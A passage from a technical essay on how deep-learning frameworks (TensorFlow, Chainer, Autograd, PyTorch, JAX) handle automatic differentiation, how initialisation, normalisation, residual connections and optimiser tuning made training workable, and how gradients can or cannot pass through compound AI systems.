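A graph like this also makes it easy to divide the work between machines. Suppose $w$ and $b$ are stored on one machine and $v$ on another. The connection that carries $h$ then crosses from the first machine to the second, so TensorFlow replaces it with a "send" operation on the first and a "receive" operation on the second. This pair transfers the value 2 in the forward pass, and another pair returns the derivative for $h$, −2, in the backward pass. The user can choose which machine holds what, but doesn't have to program the communication. Each machine keeps its own piece of the graph, so starting another training step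 takes only one short message per machine.

In this design, autodiff is an add-on library. It searches for paths from the loss back to the parameters, adds the gradient operations, and sums the contributions where paths meet. Users often replaced an operation's standard gradient with their own, for example to limit the gradient's size.

Abadi and colleagues tested how TensorFlow scales by training Inception-v3, a large image classifier, with up to 200 workers that had one GPU each. Throughput reached 2,300 images per second, or about 11.5 per worker. Each added worker brought a smaller gain, because the workers competed for the network connections and for the machines that held the parameters. If every worker waits for the slowest one before the next step, all of them use up-to-date parameters, but one slow machine delays the rest. In these tests, waiting made the median step about 10% longer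 and lengthened the slowest steps much more. To reduce the delay, the team started a few spare workers and ignored whichever results came in last. In a job with 50 workers, four spares gave the shortest steps, at 1.93 seconds. Three spares made the best use of the hardware, with a speed-up of 9.5% after allowing for the extra machines. The team measured only how fast the system ran, and left to other papers the question of how quickly the trained network became accurate.

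They also quoted an independent benchmark by Soumith Chintala, who later helped develop PyTorch. It measures, in milliseconds, one training step on a single GPU for each of four image networks of the period. Torch was an older library for the Lua language, and Neon was a framework from the company Nervana.

| Framework | AlexNet | Overfeat | OxfordNet | GoogleNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caffe | 324 | 823 | 1,068 | 1,935 |
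| Torch | 81 | 268 | 529 | 470 |
| TensorFlow | 81 | 279 | 540 | 445 |
| Neon | 87 | 211 | 320 | 270 |

Torch ran at almost the same speed as TensorFlow, although it worked very differently, carrying out each operation immediately. Abadi and colleagues attribute this to both using the same version of cuDNN, Nvidia's library of fast routines for neural networks. Caffe used simpler routines of its own, and Neon was fastest in three of the four tests, with routines that its programmers had hand-tuned in assembly language. On a single GPU, the speed of a few heavy operations seems to have mattered much more than how the framework represented the graph.

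### Recording at run time: Chainer and Autograd

Theano, Caffe and the first version of TensorFlow need the graph before they can run anything. Such a graph is called static, and it causes trouble when the sequence of operations depends on the data. Suppose the first layer of the small network feeds its output back into itself until the value passes 10. With $w = 1.5$ and $b = -1$, an input of 4 becomes 5, then 6.5, 8.75 and 12.125, which takes four rounds. An input of 3 takes six, so nobody can lay out the multiplications without knowing the input.

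Theano and TensorFlow both provide graph operations for loops. Theano has an operation called Scan, a single node that contains a smaller graph for one iteration of the loop. Its gradient is another Scan that runs through the iterations in reverse. TensorFlow uses two operations, Switch and Merge. Switch sends a value down one of two branches and a "dead" marker down the other, and Merge passes on whichever input isn't dead. In both libraries, the user has to write the loop with the framework's own constructs instead of Python's `while`.

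Chainer, which the Tokyo company Preferred Networks released in June 2015, lets people use Python's `while` loop. *Chainer* (Tokui, Okuta and colleagues, 2019) calls the older approach "define-and-run" and its own "define-by-run". The user's program runs as ordinary Python on actual numbers, and each operation computes its result and creates a node that points to its inputs. The backward pass follows these pointers from the loss back to the parameters. The nodes and pointers form a graph that includes four rounds of the loop for an input of 4 and six for an input of 3. It is called a dynamic graph because Chainer builds it afresh on every run.

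Such a graph describes only the backward pass, since the Python program already provides the instructions for the forward pass. Chainer deletes each node as soon as the backward pass has finished with it, and keeps only the values that the backward pass will use. For instance, the slope of the tanh function is 1 minus the square of its output, so Chainer can discard the input. These savings matter because reverse mode uses a lot of memory, as the previous section explained.

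Preferred Networks describes Chainer in *Deep Learning Frameworks* as the first to adopt define-by-run. This is best read as a claim about neural-network frameworks, because Autograd, a more general library, appeared at about the same time. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and colleagues wrote *Autograd* to differentiate ordinary numerical Python, including programs with loops, branches and recursion. The user imports a thin wrapper around NumPy, Python's standard library for arrays, writes a function and passes it to `grad`, which returns a new function that computes the derivative. Applying `grad` to that function gives the second derivative, and so on. In the example on the project's page, Autograd computes the derivative of tanh at 1 as 0.4199743416, and a finite-difference estimate agrees to eight decimal places.

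### PyTorch: making it fast enough

In *PyTorch*, Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019) credit Chainer and another library, DyNet, with pioneering this way of writing models, and Autograd with popularising autodiff for NumPy arrays. In PyTorch, the forward and backward passes for the small network look like this:

```python
h = torch.relu(w * x + b)
loss = (v * h - y) ** 2
loss.backward()
```

The first two lines are almost the same as in Theano, but PyTorch computes numbers immediately. A user who prints `h` after the first line will see 2. PyTorch also records each operation as it runs, and `loss.backward()` goes through the record in reverse and stores each derivative with its parameter. (TextGrad later borrowed this syntax.) Users don't have to derive the gradient of the smoother alternative to relu, because PyTorch has rules for differentiating multiplication and $\sigma$. They can still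 write their own forward and backward functions for any operation, as in Caffe, but they only have to when PyTorch cannot work out the derivative itself. The record contains only PyTorch operations, so no gradient passes through a call to a search engine.

Because users can write any Python code, they can overwrite a value that the backward pass needs. If the program changed `h` after computing the loss, the derivative for `v` would use the wrong number. PyTorch gives every array a version count to detect such changes. It handles the harmless cases automatically and reports an error in the complicated ones.

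Define-by-run had a reputation for being slow. Paszke and colleagues were willing to give up 10% of the speed for a significantly simpler tool, but not 100%. They wrote most of PyTorch in C++, including the backward pass. They also had the main processor, which runs the Python program, queue operations for the GPU without waiting for the results. In one training step of the image classifier ResNet-50, the GPU took about three times as long to do the work as the main processor took to queue it, so Python's slowness added almost no time. With very small operations, the GPU would empty the queue faster than Python could fill it, and would have to wait for Python.

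The team then compared PyTorch with other frameworks on one GPU. The table gives training speed in images per second for the first four models, in tokens (pieces of text) per second for the translation model GNMTv2, and in samples per second for the recommendation model NCF. It omits Microsoft's CNTK, which was never the fastest. A dash means the team reported no result.

| Model | Chainer | MXNet | PaddlePaddle | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
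|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 778 | 1,554 | 933 | 1,422 | 1,547 |
| VGG-19 | – | 113 | 112 | 66 | 119 |
| ResNet-50 | 219 | 218 | 192 | 200 | 212 |
| MobileNet | – | 444 | 557 | 216 | 463 |
| GNMTv2 | – | – | – | 9,631 | 15,512 |
| NCF | – | – | – | 4.8 million | 5.4 million |

PyTorch was never more than 17% behind the fastest framework, with its worst result on MobileNet, and it was 61% faster than TensorFlow at translation. These are the developers' own tests, and some are noisy. PyTorch's AlexNet result varied by about 316 images per second in either direction, so its near tie with MXNet means little. Still, the results are good evidence that recording the graph at run time need not slow a framework down much. Paszke and colleagues say the speeds are similar because all these frameworks run most of their computation in the same Nvidia libraries. The TensorFlow team had given the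 same explanation three years earlier.

### What a compiler can do with a whole graph

That explanation also suggests that the static frameworks gained little from knowing the whole graph, though in principle they could have gained more. To compute `relu(w * x + b)`, where `x` is now an array of a million numbers, a framework that carries out each operation immediately, which is called eager execution, reads a million numbers and writes a million for each of the three operations, or six million reads and writes in total. A compiler given all three operations together can fuse them into one routine that reads each number once, does all the arithmetic and writes the result, for a total of two million. Moving data to and from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic, so fusion can save a lot of time.

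Eager execution is easier to debug than a static graph because programmers can pause at any line, inspect the numbers and use Python's ordinary debugging tools. Tokui and colleagues call the static graph "essentially a black box" for such tools, and add that optimising it makes it even harder to follow.

Researchers mostly preferred eager execution, which runs each operation immediately so that they can inspect the result. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues reported that some users had already "begun to chafe" at static graphs, especially in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. In *PyTorch 2*, Ansel, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe the preference for eager execution as overwhelming and say that it pushed the older frameworks to change. TensorFlow made eager execution the default in version 2.0, in 2019, but still let users turn selected functions into graphs.

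Another group at Google built JAX, which combines Autograd's interface with a compiler. JAX treats differentiation as an operation that takes one function and returns another. If `loss` is a function of the three parameters and the data, `grad(loss)` is a function that returns their gradient. Similarly, `vmap` turns a function for one example into a function for a whole batch, and `jit` compiles a function. The user can combine these operations freely. Google's slides *Accelerated machine-learning research via composable function transformations in Python* include the line `jit(vmap(grad(loss), (None, 0)))`, which produces compiled code that computes a separate gradient for each example in a batch. An ordinary backward pass from the batch's total loss would give only the sum of those gradients.

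*Compiling machine learning programs via high-level tracing* (Frostig, Johnson and Leary, 2018) describes JAX as a tracing compiler. To compile a function, JAX runs it once with stand-ins for the actual numbers and records the operations. The stand-ins have no values, so JAX cannot evaluate a Python test such as `if z > 0`. Ansel and colleagues note that JAX's compiler does not support ordinary Python branches that depend on the data, and that it expects functions with no side effects, such as changing a variable elsewhere in the program. JAX provides its own operations for branching and looping. Its users therefore face some of Theano's restrictions, at least in the code they want to compile.

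PyTorch's developers could not easily impose such rules, because people had already written many models without them. Their earlier attempts to extract a graph went badly. One tool recorded the operations during a sample run, so it missed any branch not taken in that run. Ansel and colleagues give the example of a function that adds 1 to its input if more than one entry is non-zero, and otherwise subtracts 1. If the sample is (0, 0), the tool records only the subtraction. The recorded graph then turns (1, 1) into (0, 0) instead of (2, 2), without an error message. Another tool, TorchScript, avoided this mistake by analysing the Python source code, but it supported only part of the language. It worked on 36 of 80 models from varied open-source projects, and on none of 46 language-processing models from the Hugging Face library.

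PyTorch 2, released in March 2023, can compile a program even if parts of it don't fit into a graph. The user wraps a model in `torch.compile`. Just before Python executes a function, PyTorch examines the low-level instructions that Python has translated it into, and collects sequences of PyTorch operations into graphs. When it reaches something it can't handle, such as a call to an outside library, it ends the graph, lets Python execute that part and then starts a new graph. It also adds guards, which quickly check that the assumptions behind the compiled code still hold, for example that an array has the same size as before. If a guard fails, the function needs to be recompiled. The new method worked on 74 of the 80 open-source models and on all 46 from Hugging Face. It captured 52 of the 74 as a single graph.

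Training also requires the backward pass, which eager PyTorch assembles while the program runs. The compiler builds it in advance by running PyTorch's usual autodiff on fake arrays, which have sizes but no contents, and recording the forward and backward operations together. It then selects which intermediate values to store and which to recompute, the same trade-off as in checkpointing.

Ansel and colleagues measured average speed-ups of 2.27 times for running a trained model and 1.41 times for training, across more than 180 models on an Nvidia A100 GPU. To find out where the gains came from, they switched off parts of the compiler and retested it on the Hugging Face models. With everything on, training was 1.45 times as fast as in eager mode. Without the steps that fuse operations, it was only 0.59 times as fast, slower than eager mode, because the compiler first splits large operations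 into small ones that fusion normally recombines. The timings exclude the warm-up runs, and therefore compilation time. Compilation time hardly matters for a training job that lasts for weeks, but it could cancel the benefit in a short experiment.

PyTorch kept up with the static frameworks in the 2019 comparison, but these results show that all of them could have run a good deal faster by making fuller use of the graph. In 2016, Theano's developers, Al-Rfou and colleagues, had already proposed just-in-time compilation as a way to combine "the immediate response and flexibility of an interpreter" with the performance of a compiler, which is the approach PyTorch 2 takes.

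### What became of the frameworks

Theano's development ended in 2017, according to the review *Unveiling the frontiers of deep learning* (2023). Caffe's distinctive design gave each layer a backward function. Al-Rfou and colleagues describe its successor, Caffe2, as a rewrite that instead puts explicit gradient expressions into the graph, as Theano did. Caffe2 became part of PyTorch in 2018.

Chainer's ideas continued in PyTorch after active development of Chainer ended. In December 2019, Preferred Networks (2019) announced that it would move its research to PyTorch and only maintain Chainer. The developers explained on the Chainer (2019) site that the major frameworks were converging on similar designs, so it made more sense to support one with a larger community. They chose PyTorch as "the closest in spirit to the Chainer style of code".

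Researchers had adopted PyTorch quickly. Paszke and colleagues counted 296 papers mentioning it among the submissions to ICLR 2019, a leading machine-learning conference whose deadline fell less than two years after PyTorch's release. A paper can mention PyTorch without using it, but Preferred Networks' decision is further evidence of its appeal, since the company had good reason to prefer its own product.

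In May 2024 a notice on the Autograd project page said that nobody was maintaining the library and suggested replacing it with JAX, which some of the same people had designed. By July 2026 the notice was gone, and Maclaurin and colleagues listed three current maintainers, including one of the original authors.

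## What did the frameworks leave to human skill?

By 2019, anyone who could write a network in Python could get its gradient with one more line of code. But turn-key optimisation, which TextGrad's developers wanted for compound systems too, involves four separate properties:

1. The gradient is exact, apart from rounding error.
2. It is cheap, even with billions of parameters.
3. It composes, so programmers can join any differentiable parts and still get the gradient of the whole.
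4. Default settings work on many problems, so users don't need to adjust much themselves.

Autodiff computes exact, composable gradients efficiently, but it does not provide good default settings. Those came from separate work on how to initialise, design and update networks, and they are still far from perfect.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The backward pass multiplies the gradient by a local slope at every layer. If each of 50 layers multiplies it by 0.9, the first layer receives $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, of the original gradient. If each multiplies it by 1.1, the first layer receives about 117 times the original. Both gradients are exactly right but hard to use, because plain gradient descent has one step size for all parameters. A step size that suits the last layer would barely move the first layer when the factor is 0.9 and would move it much too far when the factor is 1.1.

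The problem is especially bad in recurrent networks, which read a sequence and apply the same weights at every step, so a sequence of 50 words acts like 50 layers. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) analyses a simple case in which the network multiplies a single number by $w$ at each step. If the number starts at 1, the output after 50 steps is $w^{50}$. Suppose the right answer is 1 and $w$ is 1.1. The output is 117, the squared error is about 13,500, and its derivative with respect to $w$ is about 1.2 million. With a step size of 0.01, gradient descent would move $w$ from 1.1 to about −12,400.

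Their remedy, gradient clipping, shrinks any gradient that exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 1, $w$ moves to 1.09 and the squared error falls to about 5,400. Clipping does not fix a gradient that has vanished, so it is better to keep the factors close to 1 from the start.

### Initialisation

A network's weights start as random numbers, and their spread determines the factor at each layer. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, worked out the right spread for networks that use relu. A unit with $n$ inputs multiplies each by a random weight and adds up the results. Relu sets about half of the values to 0, which halves their average square. The variance of the values therefore changes from one layer to the next according to

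$$\mathrm{Var}[y_l] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, n\, \mathrm{Var}[w]\; \mathrm{Var}[y_{l-1}]$$

where $y_l$ is a value in layer $l$, before relu. The variance stays constant if $\tfrac{1}{2} n \mathrm{Var}[w] = 1$, which means drawing the weights with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$. Almost the same condition keeps the gradient steady on the way back.

Many people had drawn the initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.01. He and colleagues calculated that in one network with ten convolutional layers, this would shrink the gradient about 17,000-fold between the tenth layer and the second. An earlier rule, Xavier initialisation, left out the factor of ½ for relu, so signals shrank by a factor of about 1.4 per layer. A 22-layer network still trained with the Xavier rule, though it started improving later than with the new rule. A 30-layer network trained with the new rule but stalled completely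 with the Xavier rule. Where both rules worked, the final accuracy was about the same.

### Normalisation

Initialisation controls the factors only at the start, before training changes the weights. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced a method that controls the size of the signals throughout training. The method takes each unit's values across the current batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. For example, 2, 4, 6 and 8 become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Doubling the layer's weights would change the original values to 4, 8, 12 and 16 but leave the normalised values the same. Two learned parameters then rescale and shift the result, so the network can undo the normalisation if that helps. With batch normalisation, a leading image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps, partly because training could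 use a much higher learning rate (step size).

Batch normalisation also shows why composition matters. Suppose a layer adds a parameter $b$ to its input and then subtracts the batch average. If the gradient calculation treats the average as a fixed number, a gradient step may raise $b$ by 0.1. The average then rises by 0.1 too, so the output and the loss stay the same. The next step raises $b$ by the same amount, and $b$ grows without limit. When Ioffe and Szegedy computed the normalisation outside the gradient step in early experiments, their model blew up. The solution was to include the normalisation in the backward pass. This is routine in a framework because the mean and the standard deviation are ordinary differentiable operations.

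The original explanation of why batch normalisation works has held up less well than the method. Its inventors thought it helped because later layers no longer had to keep adapting to changes in the distribution of their inputs. *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) found the link between this effect and better training "tenuous, at best". It argued that normalisation makes the loss and its gradient change more smoothly, so that larger steps are safe.

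### Residual connections

Even with good initialisation and normalisation, very deep networks trained badly. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports that a plain 56-layer network had a higher error on its training images than a 20-layer one. The deeper network could in principle have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and passing the values through the other 36 unchanged, but gradient descent did not find that solution.

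A residual connection makes it easy for a block of layers to pass its input through unchanged. It adds the block's input to its output, so the block computes $F(x) + x$, which equals $x$ when $F$ is 0. On the standard ImageNet test, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error of plain networks from 27.94% to 28.54%, but lowered that of residual networks from 27.88% to 25.03%. Users could build residual connections from Caffe's existing parts without changing the training algorithm.

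The slope of $F(x) + x$ is the slope of $F$ plus 1, so a block whose own slope is 0.01 multiplies the gradient by 1.01 instead of 0.01. Kaiming He and colleagues still thought it unlikely that residual connections work by preventing vanishing gradients, because their plain networks used batch normalisation and had gradients of a healthy size. They guessed instead that plain networks were extremely slow to train. But an unobstructed shortcut does seem to matter. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) reports that multiplying the shortcut by 0.5 hampered training, and that some shortcuts with learned parameters also did worse, even though they could have learned to pass the input through unchanged.

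Researchers still run into the problem when they change the shortcut. A recent design called Hyper-Connections replaces it with several parallel streams and lets the network learn how to mix them. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *mHC* that, in a 27-billion-parameter model, the mixing steps together could amplify a signal up to 3,000 times, and the loss jumped at around step 12,000. The DeepSeek team restored stability by requiring each mixing matrix to have non-negative entries, with every row and column adding up to 1. Mixing then amounts to averaging, however many layers the signal passes through. The large model described in the technical report *Motif 3* (2026) uses this design but needed a modification, because a different scaling factor could exceed 1 and applying it repeatedly produced extreme values.

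### Adam

The methods so far make the gradient better behaved. Adam, from Kingma and Ba (2014), *Adam*, changes how training uses it. It keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\, g \qquad s \leftarrow \beta_2 s + (1-\beta_2)\, g^2 \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat s} + \epsilon}$$

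The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at 0, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The suggested defaults are $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

On the first step, $\hat m$ is $g$ and $\sqrt{\hat s}$ is the size of $g$, so their ratio is 1 or −1. In the small network from the earlier sections, the gradients were −8 for $v$, −4 for $w$ and −2 for $b$, and Adam would raise all three parameters by 0.001. It would do the same if the gradients were a thousand times larger. A layer with small gradients can therefore learn about as fast as one with large gradients. If a parameter's gradient keeps changing sign, the positive and negative values cancel in $m$ but not in $s$, so the steps get shorter.

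Adam comes closest here to having defaults that work on many problems. Kingma and Ba wrote that its settings "typically require little tuning", but for their own experiments they searched a dense grid of settings and reported the best results. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) later found that tuning Adam's initial learning rate and the schedule for reducing it significantly improved on the defaults in every case it tested.

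### How much tuning still matters

Most large language models have been trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay). Many papers have reported optimisers that train 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that the comparisons were unfair. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, they tested eleven optimisers, including AdamW, on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" ratio of about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient amount.

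They tuned every optimiser in three stages. For small models, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until nothing helped. They then retuned only the settings whose best values depended on scale. Finally, they fitted formulas to predict good settings for the largest models. When they checked AdamW's predicted settings against a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, the losses differed by no more than 0.003.

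Many earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3. For a model with 100 million parameters, tuning only the learning rate made training with those settings up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of the claimed improvements. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, measured by the amount of text AdamW would need to reach the same loss. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best were only about 1.1 times as fast. The best settings also differed between optimisers. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a similar method. At twice its ideal learning rate, Soap, one of the better optimisers, was no longer faster than a weaker one.

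*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging. It introduces Hyperball, which fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update, so a learning rate of 0.01 always means a step of 1% of the matrix's size. Muon, an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole, was 20–30% faster than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters when combined with Hyperball, and about 10% faster with ordinary weight decay. With Hyperball, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 across networks of very different depths and widths, compared with 2 to 4 for the standard versions. A value found on a small model is therefore more likely to suit a large one.

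Both papers are about language models. AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms, tests more directly whether one set of defaults works on many problems. Its nine tasks include image classification, speech recognition, translation and predicting the properties of molecules. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 entries, each of which had to use the same settings on every task, apart from the batch size. The winner, a version of AdamW that needs no learning-rate schedule, reached the target within the time limit on six of the nine tasks. The runner-up was meant to demonstrate a newer method, AdEMAMix, but its new component needed 500,000 steps to take full effect and the tasks had at most about 113,000, so the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW.

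Kasimbeg and colleagues also tried 100 configurations of each of four optimisers on all nine tasks. The scores below are the time budget divided by the time needed to reach the target, averaged over the tasks, so higher is better. (They used projections for some runs that had not reached the target in time.)

| Optimiser | Best single configuration | Best configuration for each task | Share retained |
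|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.989 | 1.509 | 65.5% |
| DiLoCo | 0.786 | 1.279 | 61.4% |
| Muon | 0.927 | 1.973 | 47.0% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.583 | 1.403 | 41.5% |

Muon was clearly the fastest when tuned separately for each task, but NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, was slightly ahead when each optimiser used a single configuration for all tasks. These shared configurations were the ones that did best on the nine tasks tested, so they might do worse on others. The learning rate was among the most sensitive settings, and NAdamW's best learning-rate ranges barely overlapped even for two speech-recognition networks trained on the same recordings.

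Other recent papers also treat tuning as important. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compared seven optimisers on models that generate data by gradually removing noise. It called AdamW a good default if carefully tuned, and found that no optimiser was best in every case. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings that a fair AdamW baseline should tune, from the learning rate to numerical precision.

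In practice, "turn-key" has meant that people who copy a proven architecture and its recipe will usually get a network that trains, though they may use twice as much computing time as necessary. Those who invent a new architecture may first have to work out why its signals explode. This is a lower standard than the word "turn-key" suggests, but it seems a fair one for compound systems too.

### Limits of the gradient itself

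Better defaults would not remove two other limits. First, following the gradient improves only the loss somebody wrote down, which is often a stand-in for the real goal. In AlgoPerf, the target for image classification is the error rate, but the networks train on cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the network gives more probability to the right label. The error rate would be useless as a loss. If a network gives the right label a probability of 30% and a wrong one 50%, a tiny change in the weights leaves the answer wrong, so the derivative is 0.

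Choosing a good stand-in for the real goal takes judgement, and progress on the stand-in may not carry over to the goal. In the 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, but averaged 66.98% on ten language benchmarks, against AdamW's 67.15%. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* advises judging optimisers by sample quality as well as loss, because the optimiser with the lower loss may not produce the better samples.

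The gradient also describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose $b$ in the small network were −4 instead of −1. The input to relu would be 1.5 × 2 − 4 = −1, so relu would return 0, the network would output 0, and the loss would be 9. All three derivatives would be 0, so gradient descent on this example would never change anything, although raising $b$ to −1 would cut the loss to 4. There is also no derivative for adding a layer or a shortcut. Kaiming He and colleagues came up with residual connections by thinking about why a deeper network had done worse.

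## How far can numerical gradients reach into a compound system?

Researchers were building systems from several modules before language models existed, and they trained some of them end to end with gradient descent. This worked because they kept the links between the trained modules differentiable, which is rarely possible in today's compound systems. There are ways to get a numerical training signal past links that aren't differentiable, but the signal is much noisier than a gradient from a backward pass and usually takes far more computation to obtain.

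### Two systems that gradients could train

LeCun, Bottou, Bengio and Haffner (1998) described a cheque reader in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*. One module finds the amount on the cheque, and another cuts it into pieces that might be single characters. A neural network then gives each piece a penalty for every character it could be, and a final module looks for the valid amount with the lowest total penalty. Digits often touch, so the system proposes many overlapping cuts and keeps them all in a graph, where each path from one end to the other is one way to read the amount.

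Its developers could train the recogniser on whole amounts, using a loss such as

$$L = C_{\text{correct}} - C_{\text{best}}$$

where $C_{\text{correct}}$ is the lowest penalty of any path that spells the right amount, and $C_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest penalty of any path. Suppose the cheque is for 34, the best path for "34" has a penalty of 1.5, and a path for "36" has 1.2. The loss is 0.3. Its derivative is 1 for each penalty on the correct path and −1 for each penalty on the winning path, and these cancel where the two paths overlap. What remains is a signal to lower the penalty for "4" on the last piece and raise the one for "6", and backpropagation carries it into the network's weights. LeCun and colleagues called such designs graph transformer networks, which have nothing to do with the transformers inside language models. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, theirs read 82% correctly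 with 1% errors and rejected the rest. The previous system had read 68% with the same error rate, though the new one differed in more than its training.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) trained a retriever together with a language model in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. One network, the query encoder, turns the question into a vector. Another has already turned each of 21 million Wikipedia passages into a vector, and the retriever finds the passages whose vectors match the question best. The generator, a language model, considers each of the top few passages $d$ separately, and the system averages the results:

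$$p(a \mid q) \approx \sum_{d} p_\eta(d \mid q)\; p_\theta(a \mid q, d)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is the answer, and $\eta$ and $\theta$ are the parameters of the query encoder and the generator. Suppose the retriever gives a passage about Radiohead a weight of 0.6 and a passage about Thom Yorke a weight of 0.4. The generator gives Yorke's correct date of birth a probability of 0.1 from the first passage and 0.8 from the second, so the total probability is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. The derivative of this total with respect to a passage's matching score is the passage's weight times the difference between the probability of the correct answer from that passage and the total. This is 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.38) = 0.168 for the Yorke passage and −0.168 for the Radiohead passage. The query encoder therefore learns to favour the more useful passage, although nobody has labelled it as useful.

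On questions that people had typed into Google, training the query encoder raised accuracy to 44.0%, from 41.2% with the encoder frozen. Lewis and colleagues kept the passage encoder frozen, because changing it would mean recomputing all 21 million passage vectors. Passages ranked outside the top few also get no gradient, however useful they would have been.

The cheque reader keeps every candidate cut until the end, and the retriever passes on several weighted passages instead of just one. Because both systems delay selecting one option, a small change in a weight makes a small change in the loss.

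### Where the two-hop system breaks the chain

The two-hop question-answering system from the first section makes a discrete choice at every step. When a language model writes the second query, it computes a differentiable probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one token. Suppose it gives "Yorke" a probability of 0.7 and "Greenwood", another member of the band, 0.3. Raising 0.7 to 0.71 will nearly always leave the query unchanged, but will occasionally replace the whole name. The next module receives only the chosen word, so the probabilities and any derivatives with respect to them are lost.

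The search engine adds another break, as the first section explained, and a code interpreter behaves in much the same way. Renaming a variable leaves the program's output unchanged, while deleting a bracket produces an error message. Conditional steps also cause problems. Lee and colleagues represent each condition as a function that returns 0 or 1, whose derivative is 0 everywhere except at the point where it switches. If the system skips its second search, the backward pass gives no information about what that search would have contributed.

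Branching is less of a problem inside a single network. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) contrasts compound systems with mixture-of-experts models, which route each input to specialised sub-networks and still train by backpropagation. Backpropagation works here because these models typically multiply each sub-network's output by a differentiable routing weight.

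Closed commercial models are a more mundane obstacle. The derivatives exist inside them, but the customer receives only text.

### Relaxations and soft prompts

One way round sampling is to pass on a blend of words. Inside a language model, every token has a vector, its embedding. A continuous relaxation sends the next model a weighted average of embeddings instead of one token. In a common version, the Gumbel-softmax, the weights are

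$$\tilde{y}_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $g_i$ is random noise that plays the part of sampling, and $\tau$ is a temperature. Ignoring the noise, a temperature of 1 gives "Yorke" and "Greenwood" their original weights of 0.7 and 0.3. At 0.5 the weights are about 0.84 and 0.16, and at 0.1 "Yorke" has more than 0.999. Low temperatures make the blend more like a real word, but they also make the gradient more erratic, because the function is turning back into a switch.

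Passing a blend of possible words can connect two language models if the developer has both models' weights and the second model can read the first one's embeddings. It does not help with an ordinary search engine, which cannot look up a blend of 84% "Yorke" and 16% "Greenwood".

A soft prompt applies the same idea to the instructions. The developer replaces the words of a prompt with, say, 20 free vectors, freezes the model's weights, and trains the vectors by gradient descent. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, that is about 82,000 parameters, very few compared with billions of weights. The trained vectors work only in the model used to train them, and people usually can't interpret them. Some methods therefore convert the vectors into the nearest tokens, which can lose part of what training gained. *LLM as a Complementary Optimizer to Gradient Descent* (2024) alternates between gradient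 descent and a language model. It shows the language model the prompts gradient descent has found so far, asks for better ones, and restarts gradient descent from the suggestions. This is meant to escape local optima, and the combined procedure adds at most 30 iterations.

Soft prompts make the instructions differentiable, but not the connections between modules. To train a soft prompt for the module that writes the second query, a developer still needs a loss for that module, but the only score available comes after another search and another model call.

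### Estimating a gradient from the score alone

The score-function estimator needs no derivative of the search engine, the interpreter or the metric. It relies on the fact that, although a sampled query has no derivative, the probability of sampling it does. If $R(y)$ is the score that follows from output $y$, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_y R(y)\, \frac{\partial p_\theta(y)}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[ R(y)\, \frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y)}{\partial \theta} \right]$$

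The second step uses the identity $\partial p = p \, \partial \log p$, which turns a sum over every possible output into an average over outputs that the system samples. In 1992 Ronald Williams, who co-wrote the 1986 backpropagation paper, published REINFORCE, a family of learning rules based on this identity.

For instance, suppose the query writer chooses between a specific query, which leads to a correct answer 60% of the time, and a vague one, which does so 50% of the time. It picks the specific one with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\theta})$, and $\theta$ starts at 0, so $p$ is 0.5. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is then 0.5 for the specific query and −0.5 for the vague one. A correct answer adds the derivative for the chosen query to the estimate, and a wrong answer adds nothing. The average is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, which equals the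 derivative of the expected score.

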